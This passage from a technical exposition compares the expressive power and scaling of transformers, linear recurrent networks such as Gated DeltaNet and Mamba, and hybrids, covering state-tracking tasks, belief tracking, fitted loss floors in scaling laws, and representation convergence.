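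Probing is one way to tell the algorithms apart. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal vectors at a given layer. With a tree and 128 updates, a probe for the full state can succeed at 8 positions after three layers, 32 after five, 64 after six and all 128 after seven. Both algorithms should show this exponential growth with depth, but only the parity-associative one should also let a probe predict parity perfectly at every position from an early layer on.

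Patching tests which information the network uses, rather than which information a probe can read. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies internal vectors from the first run into the second, and measures how often the second run then gives the first run's answer. In prefix patching, the copied vectors come from a stretch of positions at the start of the text.

Suppose the network uses the parity-associative algorithm. If the two inputs have the same parity, the part of the vectors that stores parity is already correct. The patch then only needs to restore the tree's part, so the results look like those of a network that uses only the tree. If the parities differ, the results look different because the patch must also restore the parity, which the network collected from all positions at once. Averaged over both kinds of input pairs, patching should restore the answer half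 the time at some combinations of layer and position, and always at others. A network that uses only the tree should have no region where patching restores the answer half the time.

Both algorithms need about log₂ n layers for n updates, so neither avoids the depth limit. When the text is too long for the network's depth, a network that relies on the tree alone can only guess the product of a random word, while one whose parity stage still works can determine whether the product is even or odd. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no predictor in TC0 can do noticeably better than using parity alone on long random words over S5, so the parity-associative algorithm degrades towards the best predictor that the circuit limit allows.

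### Training to length 100 and testing to 300

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues tested their hierarchy of recurrent networks, in which networks with nonlinear updates can solve L-complete problems and DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve PNC1-complete ones. They trained two-layer networks on 70,000 examples with up to 100 vertices or matrices each, then tested them on examples with up to 300.

The first task was the path problem in sorted graphs, where the network must decide whether a path leads from the first vertex to the last. All the networks did well on graphs of up to 100 vertices. On larger graphs, only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed nearly perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 got much worse.

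The hierarchy predicts this for the general problem, but the test graphs are much easier. The generator randomly splits vertices 0 to n into two groups and connects each vertex to the next one in its group, which gives two separate paths. Vertices i and i + 1 are in the same group exactly when an edge joins them, so vertices 0 and n are on the same path exactly when the number of missing edges between consecutive vertices is even.

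For example, let the groups be 0, 1, 4, 6 and 2, 3, 5. The edges are 0→1, 1→4, 4→6, 2→3 and 3→5. Four pairs of consecutive numbers have no edge between them (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 5 and 6), and four is even, so a path leads from 0 to 6.

On these graphs, the L-complete problem reduces to parity. Parity is in TC0, and a linear recurrent layer with negative eigenvalues can track it, so the theory does not predict that linear networks must fail here. Their failure beyond the training lengths shows that they did not learn the parity rule in a form that works for longer texts. The nonlinear network either learned the rule in such a form or learned to follow the path.

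The second task is to multiply 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1, and it has two versions. In the modular version, the network computes one entry of the running product modulo a prime after every matrix. The invertible matrices modulo a fixed prime form a finite group that is not solvable, so this state-tracking problem is as hard as S5. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network were almost perfect up to 100 matrices and somewhat worse beyond that. The transformer and Mamba did poorly even at the training lengths. A two-layer transformer using the tree could combine only four matrices, so we can't infer from this result whether a transformer with seven or more layers would learn the task.

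In the other version, the network must decide whether the top-left entry of the exact product is zero. The same three designs were perfect or nearly perfect at every length. The transformer got much worse beyond the training lengths, and Mamba improved with length but still did much worse than those three.

The theorem that DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can multiply such matrices assumes that the number of bits of precision grows with the length of the text. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 17 million, and the product of 17 matrices can already have larger entries. Near-perfect accuracy at 300 matrices therefore suggests that the networks used some regularity in the data instead of the exact product. One such regularity is that a product stays zero once all its entries are zero. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues describe balancing the yes and no answers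 as optional for this task. Without balancing, accuracy could change with length just because one answer becomes more common.

### Tracking a belief

In all these tasks, the text determines the state. Most text leaves some of the state uncertain, so the Bayes-optimal predictor must keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A network's design can affect how it approximates this belief.

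Suppose a switch starts on or off with equal probability and flips with probability 0.1 between readings. A sensor reports its position correctly 80% of the time. After each reading, the optimal predictor updates the probability that the switch is on. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "on" to the probability of "off". A reading of "on" adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds, and a reading of "off" subtracts the same amount. Between readings, the possible flip pulls the log-odds towards zero by a factor that depends on their current value.

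A single attention head produces a weighted sum of contributions from earlier positions. The weight can depend on how long ago a reading was and on the reading itself, but not on the readings in between. For three readings, weights of 1.39, 1.05 and 0.58, from the newest to the oldest, give the correct belief when all three agree. They are slightly wrong in other cases:

| Last three readings | Exact belief that the switch is on | Belief from the weighted sum |
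|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| on, on, off | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| on, off, on | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| on, off, off | 16.0% | 13.5% |

The error arises because the oldest "on" should add 0.58 to the log-odds if the next reading was also "on" but 0.77 if it was "off", and a fixed weight can't equal both. A network with more heads or layers can correct this, which fits Feder and Urbanke's finding that, on a source with hidden states, eight-layer transformers came closer to the Bayesian predictor than two-layer ones.

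The design determines the form of the error, but the error barely affects the log loss. After "on, off, on", the weighted sum gives the next reading a 60.3% chance of being "on" instead of the optimal 62.1%, which raises the expected log loss by 0.0007 nats. A predictor's internal belief can therefore differ recognisably from the optimal one with almost no increase in loss.

A linear recurrent layer can represent this belief exactly. Its state holds two numbers, one for "on" and one for "off", and each reading multiplies them by a matrix that accounts for the possible flip and the reliability of the sensor. The output step divides each number by their sum to get probabilities. The numbers shrink because each reading multiplies their sum by the probability of that reading.

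### Why linear recurrent networks may fall behind

Siems and colleagues expect linear recurrent networks to have trouble with real code because of this shrinking. A program may branch on a random number or on data that is not in the text. A model may also skip a loop that takes a lot of computation, or have to work out an input from an output that several inputs could produce. In each case the model needs a probability distribution over possible states, which later print statements narrow down.

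For example, a program holds a list of two items, [a, b], and swaps them with probability 1/2. The optimal predictor then gives each order probability 1/2. If the program prints the first item and it is a, the predictor gives [a, b] probability 1. In general, after a print, the optimal predictor sets the probability of every state inconsistent with the output to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

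The rescaling factor depends on the current belief. In a linear recurrent layer, the transition matrix depends only on the token, so the layer cannot apply this factor and has to leave rescaling to the output step. Siems and colleagues give an example with three states. One could think of a job that has crashed (state 1) or is running in one of two modes (states 2 and 3). At each step it crashes with probability 1/2, and then the log shows that it is still running. The optimal belief stays at 1/2 for each mode. The unscaled state halves each time:

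(0, 1/2, 1/2) → (0, 1/4, 1/4) → (0, 1/8, 1/8) → …

In 16-bit floating point, the smallest positive value is 2^(−24), so after 24 steps both entries round to zero and the layer loses the belief. A nonlinear recurrent network can keep the belief by rescaling its state at every step. In this example, a linear layer could also keep it by doubling its state whenever the job is logged as running, but only because the right factor is the same every time.

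Tracking a joint belief over arrangements of n variables also takes a lot of memory, because it needs one number for each of the n! arrangements, which is 120 for five variables and about 3.6 million for ten. Siems and colleagues therefore also study a marginal representation, an n × n table of the probability that each variable holds each value, which needs only 25 numbers for five variables and 100 for ten. When a print shows that variable i holds value j, the layer can set that entry to 1 regardless of its previous value, so entries that prints regularly confirm do not fade.

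Some sequences of prints still make it fail. Suppose a program with three variables repeatedly swaps the second and third with probability 1/2, then prints the second, which has its original value every time. The third must then also have its original value, but the program never prints it, so its entry in the table falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

The marginal table has another weakness, which more precision cannot fix. Suppose a program rotates the list [1, 2, 3] by zero, one or two places, chosen at random, and then prints the first item, which is 1. The list cannot have moved, so the second item must be 2. But after the rotation, every entry of the marginal table is 1/3. From the table and the printed 1, a predictor can infer only that the other two positions hold 2 and 3 in some order, so it gives each order probability 1/2. Its loss on the second item is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while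 the optimal predictor's loss is 0. The joint representation avoids this loss but uses more memory.

The joint representation's difficulty with small numbers arises on hardware with a fixed number of bits, rather than when precision can grow with n. The representation's update is a weighted automaton, a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers, and Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that a four-layer DeltaNet can simulate any such automaton with polynomially many bits of precision. For a linear layer with full matrices, log precision is enough, because a floating-point exponent with a few times log n bits can represent numbers as small as 2^(−n), and adding and multiplying positive numbers causes only small relative errors.

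On such hardware, a linear network could in principle treat each possible belief as a separate state of a finite automaton. Siems and colleagues calculate that this would take 10^81 states for the marginal table of ten variables with ten levels per entry. They call their constructions strong evidence that linear networks have an inherent difficulty here, but not a proof, because another representation might avoid this difficulty. They report no training experiment comparing linear and nonlinear networks on such programs, and their tests with Python sessions used only commands whose effect the text states in full.

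## Whether architecture shows in the loss of language models

Different architectures learn clearly different things on shuffles and short programs. In ordinary text, only a few tokens depend on such tasks, and log loss averages over all tokens. To find out whether architecture still matters on ordinary text, researchers train several model families at many sizes on the same text and extrapolate how their losses fall.

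### The floor in a scaling law

A language model's loss falls smoothly as its size and its training data grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues described this in 2022 with a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the five constants A, B, α, β and E to the losses of models they have trained. A larger model would reduce A/N^α, and more data would reduce B/D^β. E, often called the irreducible loss, is the loss that would remain with infinite size and data. If architectures have different limits, they should have different values of E.

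*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates E with the entropy of the text. This is correct if the model's divergence from the source goes to zero as N and D grow. If the loss of a family's bounded optimum stays above the entropy, its E also includes the remaining divergence. Only that part of E can differ between families trained on the same text.

Strictly, E should be the same for all these families on a corpus whose texts have limited length, because wide enough networks of each family can handle such texts. But E is fitted to models of moderate size, so the fitted values could still show that one family's loss levels off early at practical scales.

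The difference may also be too small to see. A predictor that can only guess where one of five balls ended up loses ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats on that token. Such tokens would have to make up about 1.9% of all tokens to raise its E by 0.03 nats, even if the predictor had no earlier answers to help it.

### Three architectures on the same text

Merrill, Li and colleagues fitted this formula to three architectures: a transformer based on the Allen Institute's open model Olmo 3, a purely recurrent network of Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, and a hybrid with three such layers for every attention layer. They trained each at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. The data, optimiser settings and evaluation were the same for all three. They measured average loss on 11 held-out collections, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers.

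Each run provided five measurements, for a total of 35 per architecture, because the learning-rate schedule could decay to zero at any chosen point and then resume. With all five constants free, the formula fit the measurements almost perfectly, but many combinations of constants fit about equally well, and the uncertainty intervals were wide. Merrill, Li and colleagues therefore repeated the fits with both exponents fixed at 0.22 for every architecture.

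| Architecture | E, free exponents | E, shared exponents | B, shared exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 (1.11–1.87) | 1.55 (1.52–1.58) | 94.9 (89.3–101.4) |
| Hybrid | 1.60 (1.25–1.72) | 1.58 (1.56–1.59) | 83.7 (79.9–87.0) |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.46 (1.16–1.75) | 1.61 (1.59–1.62) | 90.8 (87.4–93.3) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. The hybrid's data coefficient B is 12% lower than the transformer's, and the intervals do not overlap. Because the exponent β is small, the hybrid needs about 43% fewer tokens to reach the same value of B/D^β. The size coefficient A also slightly favours the hybrid, but its intervals overlap.

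The values of E do not show which architecture has the lowest floor. The transformer's floor is the highest of the three when the exponents are free and the lowest when they are shared. The two fits put the purely recurrent network's floor at 1.46 and 1.61, although both explain 99.94% of the variance in the same measurements. With shared exponents, its floor is clearly above the transformer's, as one might expect from the limit on recall, but with free exponents it is below.

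Even the narrow intervals may understate the uncertainty, because Merrill, Li and colleagues resampled the 35 measurements as if they were independent, but each group of five came from one run. With one run per size, the data also cannot show how much the loss varies between random starting weights.

### The 7-billion-parameter models

The same group then trained Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens. It reached Olmo 3 7B's loss on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. The average loss at the end of training was 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for the transformer.

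This comparison is less controlled than the scaling study. Olmo 3 7B attends only to a sliding window of recent tokens in three quarters of its layers, and the hybrid replaces those layers with recurrent ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing a restricted form of attention. The hybrid also has slightly more parameters (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion) and was trained with a few different settings.

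The 7B models provide a check on E. At this size, the hybrid's lower A and B should reduce its loss by about 0.03, but its higher E in the shared-exponent fit cancels that gain, so the fit predicts almost the same loss for both models. The hybrid's loss was 0.03 lower, even though the transformer had trained on slightly more tokens. This suggests that the transformer's lower E in the shared fit may be an artefact. Merrill, Li and colleagues suggest the same of the hybrid's lower E in the free fit.

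The free fits also predict the loss that each architecture would reach with the best split of a given amount of computation between size and data:

| Training compute (operations) | Transformer | Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet only | Hybrid's advantage over transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 0.11 |
| 10^19 | 3.12 | 3.04 | 3.10 | 0.08 |
| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 0.07 |
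| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 2.49 | 0.05 |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 0.04 |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 0.03 |

The hybrid's advantage shrinks as compute grows, as it would if the two families were approaching the same floor at different speeds. However, the largest run in the scaling study used only about 10^21 operations, so the last two rows are extrapolations. From 10^21 onwards, the intervals for the hybrid's advantage include zero. The fitted floors are 0.05 apart, so the gap between these curves would eventually widen again, which is probably another artefact of the fit.

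### Why E is hard to measure

The lowest loss in the scaling study was 2.474, about 0.9 above the fitted floors. By the transformer's shared-exponent fit, bringing the loss within 0.1 of E would take roughly 160 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens. E is therefore an extrapolation to models far larger than any in the study, and a small change in the exponents moves it a lot. The free fit's prediction for Olmo 3 32B was off by 0.03, as much as the gap between the two 7B models.

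Other work on scaling laws has run into the same problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of irreducible loss, E, among the main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving E out makes the exponents much too small and the fits much worse. It also reports that the two-variable Chinchilla formula generally fits poorly compared with standard machine-learning methods and has no theoretical basis.

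The estimated loss floor depends on the formula as well as on the data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the Chinchilla and Farseer formulas for models trained on code. The Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor, while Farseer gives one near zero. The paper favours Farseer because almost no prefix of 4,095 tokens occurs more than once in a finite corpus, so a large model could predict the next token with near certainty. This argument applies only to text in the corpus, and the entropy of the source is still a floor for the loss on new text.

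### A theory of tasks learned one by one

To explain why the ability to track swaps would help with web pages and general knowledge, Merrill, Li and colleagues start from a model of scaling that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this model, text consists of many separate tasks, and each token depends on exactly one. The k-th most common task appears with probability proportional to k^−(α+1). A network learns the most common tasks first, and it needs T examples and C parameters for each. Each task is either learned or not, but the average loss over thousands of tasks falls as a smooth power law.

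Merrill, Li and colleagues add that an architecture cannot express a randomly chosen share ε of the tasks. A token from an unlearned task has loss L₀. Learning a task lowers the loss by Δ if the architecture can express it and by Δ′ ≤ Δ if it can only approximate it. Tasks of the second kind may also need more examples, T′ ≥ T, and more parameters, C′ ≥ C. With unlimited parameters and data, the network learns every task as well as it can, and the loss that remains is

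L∞ = L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′

Suppose L₀ = 5 and Δ = 3.5, and that a transformer cannot express 10% of the tasks and a hybrid cannot express 5%. If approximating a task lowers the loss by only Δ′ = 1.5, the architectures have different limits, with a floor of 5 − 3.15 − 0.15 = 1.70 for the transformer and 5 − 3.325 − 0.075 = 1.60 for the hybrid.

If approximation works as well as the real solution, then Δ′ = Δ and both floors are 1.50. The architectures can still differ in how many examples they need, which affects the data coefficient:

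B ∝ (1 − ε)Δ·T^β + εΔ′·T′^β

With β = 0.22 and T′ = 1,000·T, an inexpressible task counts 4.57 times as much as an expressible one. The transformer's coefficient is then 1.15 times the hybrid's, close to the measured ratio of 94.9 / 83.7 = 1.13. Many other choices also give the measured ratio, such as ε = 4% for the transformer, ε = 0 for the hybrid and T′ ≈ 800·T, so the measurements cannot determine ε.

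Merrill, Li and colleagues think their results fit best with Δ′ = Δ, C′ = C and T′ > T, meaning that a transformer can learn the inexpressible tasks equally well and with the same number of parameters, but needs more examples of them. The formula for B supports the need for more examples, because a smaller Δ′ alone would give the transformer a slightly lower B than the hybrid, and they measured a higher one. If this is right, every architecture has the same irreducible loss, L₀ − Δ, and expressive power only makes training more efficient.

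That version fits poorly with the theory's reasoning. Merrill, Li and colleagues expect a network to use a large lookup table to approximate a task it cannot express, which should take more parameters as well as more examples. They attribute the gains on unrelated tasks to the parameters that a more expressive network frees for other uses, but if C′ = C, it frees none. Their measurements would also fit a small difference in C, because the intervals for A are wide enough to hide one.

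They call the theory a plausible explanation but warn against relying on its exact coefficients and exponents, since it does not model how networks learn. They add that better estimates of the irreducible loss could change which version fits best.

### Testing whether expressive power is the cause

As in the synthetic tests, the clearest check is to remove the negative eigenvalues, which Gated DeltaNet needs to follow long programs. If the hybrid scales better because it can track state, removing them should make its scaling worse.

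The table shows the loss, in bits per byte of text, on a set of maths, code and question-answering benchmarks for three of the seven sizes. Lower is better.

| Architecture | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet only, no negative eigenvalues | 0.798 | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
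| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Removing negative eigenvalues made almost no difference except in the hybrid at 370 million parameters, and at the two larger sizes the versions without them were slightly better. Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They add that Gated DeltaNet might be able to solve some NC1-complete problems without negative eigenvalues, which is an open question.

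The results for Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, offer some support for the theory. Mamba-2 is also confined to TC0, and both its hybrid and purely recurrent versions did worse than their Gated DeltaNet counterparts at every size. At 1 billion parameters, the Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the transformer too.

But Gated DeltaNet differs from Mamba-2 in more than its ability to swap entries. It can also overwrite the value stored under a single key, which doesn't require negative eigenvalues. Mishra and colleagues credit this update rule with much better recall in linear recurrent networks. Better use of memory, unlike the ability to track shuffles, would explain why Gated DeltaNet beats Mamba-2 with or without negative eigenvalues.

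The results on code do not favour the expressivity explanation either. Programs are the text most likely to require state tracking, yet after the main stage of training Olmo Hybrid scored 17.1 on a group of coding benchmarks, against 19.6 for Olmo 3. After further training on curated data, it led slightly, 32.9 to 32.1. Merrill, Li and colleagues also mention more stable training as a possible reason for the hybrid's gains.

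### Other recurrent and hybrid models

A recurrent architecture can use compute more efficiently than transformers without being more expressive. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models' recurrent layer, mLSTM, multiplies its memory by a scalar gate at each token, so its transitions commute and, like Mamba, it cannot track five cups. Yet the xLSTM models had a lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget tested, over a range of nearly five orders of magnitude.

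Recurrent layers need less compute than attention on long texts, so the same compute can train a larger xLSTM model. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against number of parameters for the best model at each amount of compute, transformers and xLSTM models fell close to a single line. They call this a universal relationship between performance and size. If the two families had different limits, they would fall on separate lines. The result covers only models of up to 7 billion parameters, from two families that share the TC0 bound.

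Mishra and colleagues tested a hybrid that does have greater expressive power, because its M²RNN layer has a nonlinear update and can do everything an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network can. In models with 7 billion parameters, this hybrid's perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than that of a Gated DeltaNet hybrid whose recurrent state was three times as large. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so if the perplexity is about 10, the loss differs by 0.04 to 0.05 nats. Replacing one recurrent layer of an existing hybrid gave similar gains in accuracy.

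Greater expressivity could explain these gains, but the layers differ in several ways, so other differences could also be responsible. Mishra and colleagues attribute the poor record of earlier nonlinear networks in language modelling mainly to their small states. They also group Gated DeltaNet with networks that have diagonal transition matrices, although Gated DeltaNet's are not diagonal.

Several companies now train large hybrids, and the choice of recurrent layer determines whether one pass can solve the S5 word problem at every length:

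| Model | Recurrent layer | S5 word problem |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Can |
| M²RNN hybrid | Nonlinear | Can |
| Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 | Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | Unknown |
| Nemotron-H, Nemotron 3 Nano, Falcon H1 | Mamba-2 | Cannot, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| xLSTM 7B (no attention) | mLSTM | Cannot, unless TC0 = NC1 |

The Mamba-2 hybrids cannot compute functions outside TC0, because they stack a fixed number of attention and Mamba-2 layers and both kinds are in TC0. Comparing these models' scores would not show the effect of this difference in expressive power, because, as Merrill, Li and colleagues point out, the models also differ in training data and budget. The budgets range from 2 trillion tokens for xLSTM 7B to 25 trillion for Nemotron 3 Nano.

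Average loss can also hide large differences on particular tokens. Falcon Mamba 7B, which has no attention layers, is close to Olmo 3 7B in size and number of training tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, its score fell from 68.2 at 4,000 tokens to 0 at 64,000, while Olmo 3's fell from 94.9 to 67.8. The models were trained on different data, but a gap this large is consistent with the weakness of recurrent networks in recall. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on a detail tens of thousands of tokens back, so failing on all of them would barely change the average loss.

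### Do the families converge inside?

Some researchers look for convergence in the internal vectors, or representations, that networks compute for the same inputs. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, the representations of more capable models approach a shared statistical model of the world, whatever their architecture or training data, and even if one model processes images and another text.

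*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds that much of the apparent convergence between networks comes from how researchers measure similarity. Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. Even for unrelated networks, the expected score grows roughly with d/n, where d is the dimension of the representation vectors and n is the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks do too, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

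To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network so that they no longer match those of the other, and recompute the score many times. Only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores counts as similarity. To correct for the depth effect, they take the best match among all layers after each shuffle.

After this correction, the convergence in global measures largely disappears. The networks still agree about which inputs are closest to a given one, but not about the distances to them. The baseline for this neighbour agreement is low at any width. With 1,024 inputs and 10 neighbours each, unrelated networks share about 1% of neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the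 original link between a model's performance and its similarity to others held only for the nearest-neighbour measure.

Any claim of convergence also depends on which differences the measure ignores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a result of Simon Kornblith and colleagues that, apart from degenerate cases, any two networks look identical if the measure ignores all invertible linear transformations and the vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs. If a measure instead required the distances between vectors to be equal in both networks, almost no two networks would count as converged.

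Comparisons of Mamba with transformers depend heavily on the criterion used. Several use sparse autoencoders, which express each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

- *Towards Universality* (2024) finds most features quite similar in the two architectures. Both also have comparable circuits for induction, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, although Mamba's differs in what the paper calls an "Off-by-One" motif.
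- Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compares Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens. For 99.98% of Mamba's features, the overlap with the transformer's features is near the top of the range. Nagaraj calls this preliminary support for universal features.
- *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between the architectures but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and finds that just 5% of features transfer from one to the other.

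The last result is compatible with the other two, because features in two networks can respond to the same words even if the networks use those features differently. *Towards Universality* also warns that sparse autoencoders recover only some of a network's features and may miss rare ones that differ between architectures. Comparing Mamba with a transformer cannot test the S5 limit, because both are confined to TC0.

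Comparing two networks' representations cannot prove whether they make the same predictions. The averaging formula for the best predictors suggests a more direct test. One could give a transformer and a recurrent network the same texts, average their logits, and measure how far the loss of the average falls below the mean of the two networks' losses. This gap measures how much their predictions disagree. Two transformers trained from different random initializations would provide the baseline. If the mixed pair disagreed more than the two transformers, and the excess persisted as the models grew, that would be evidence that the two architectures converge to different predictors, even if their losses were equal.
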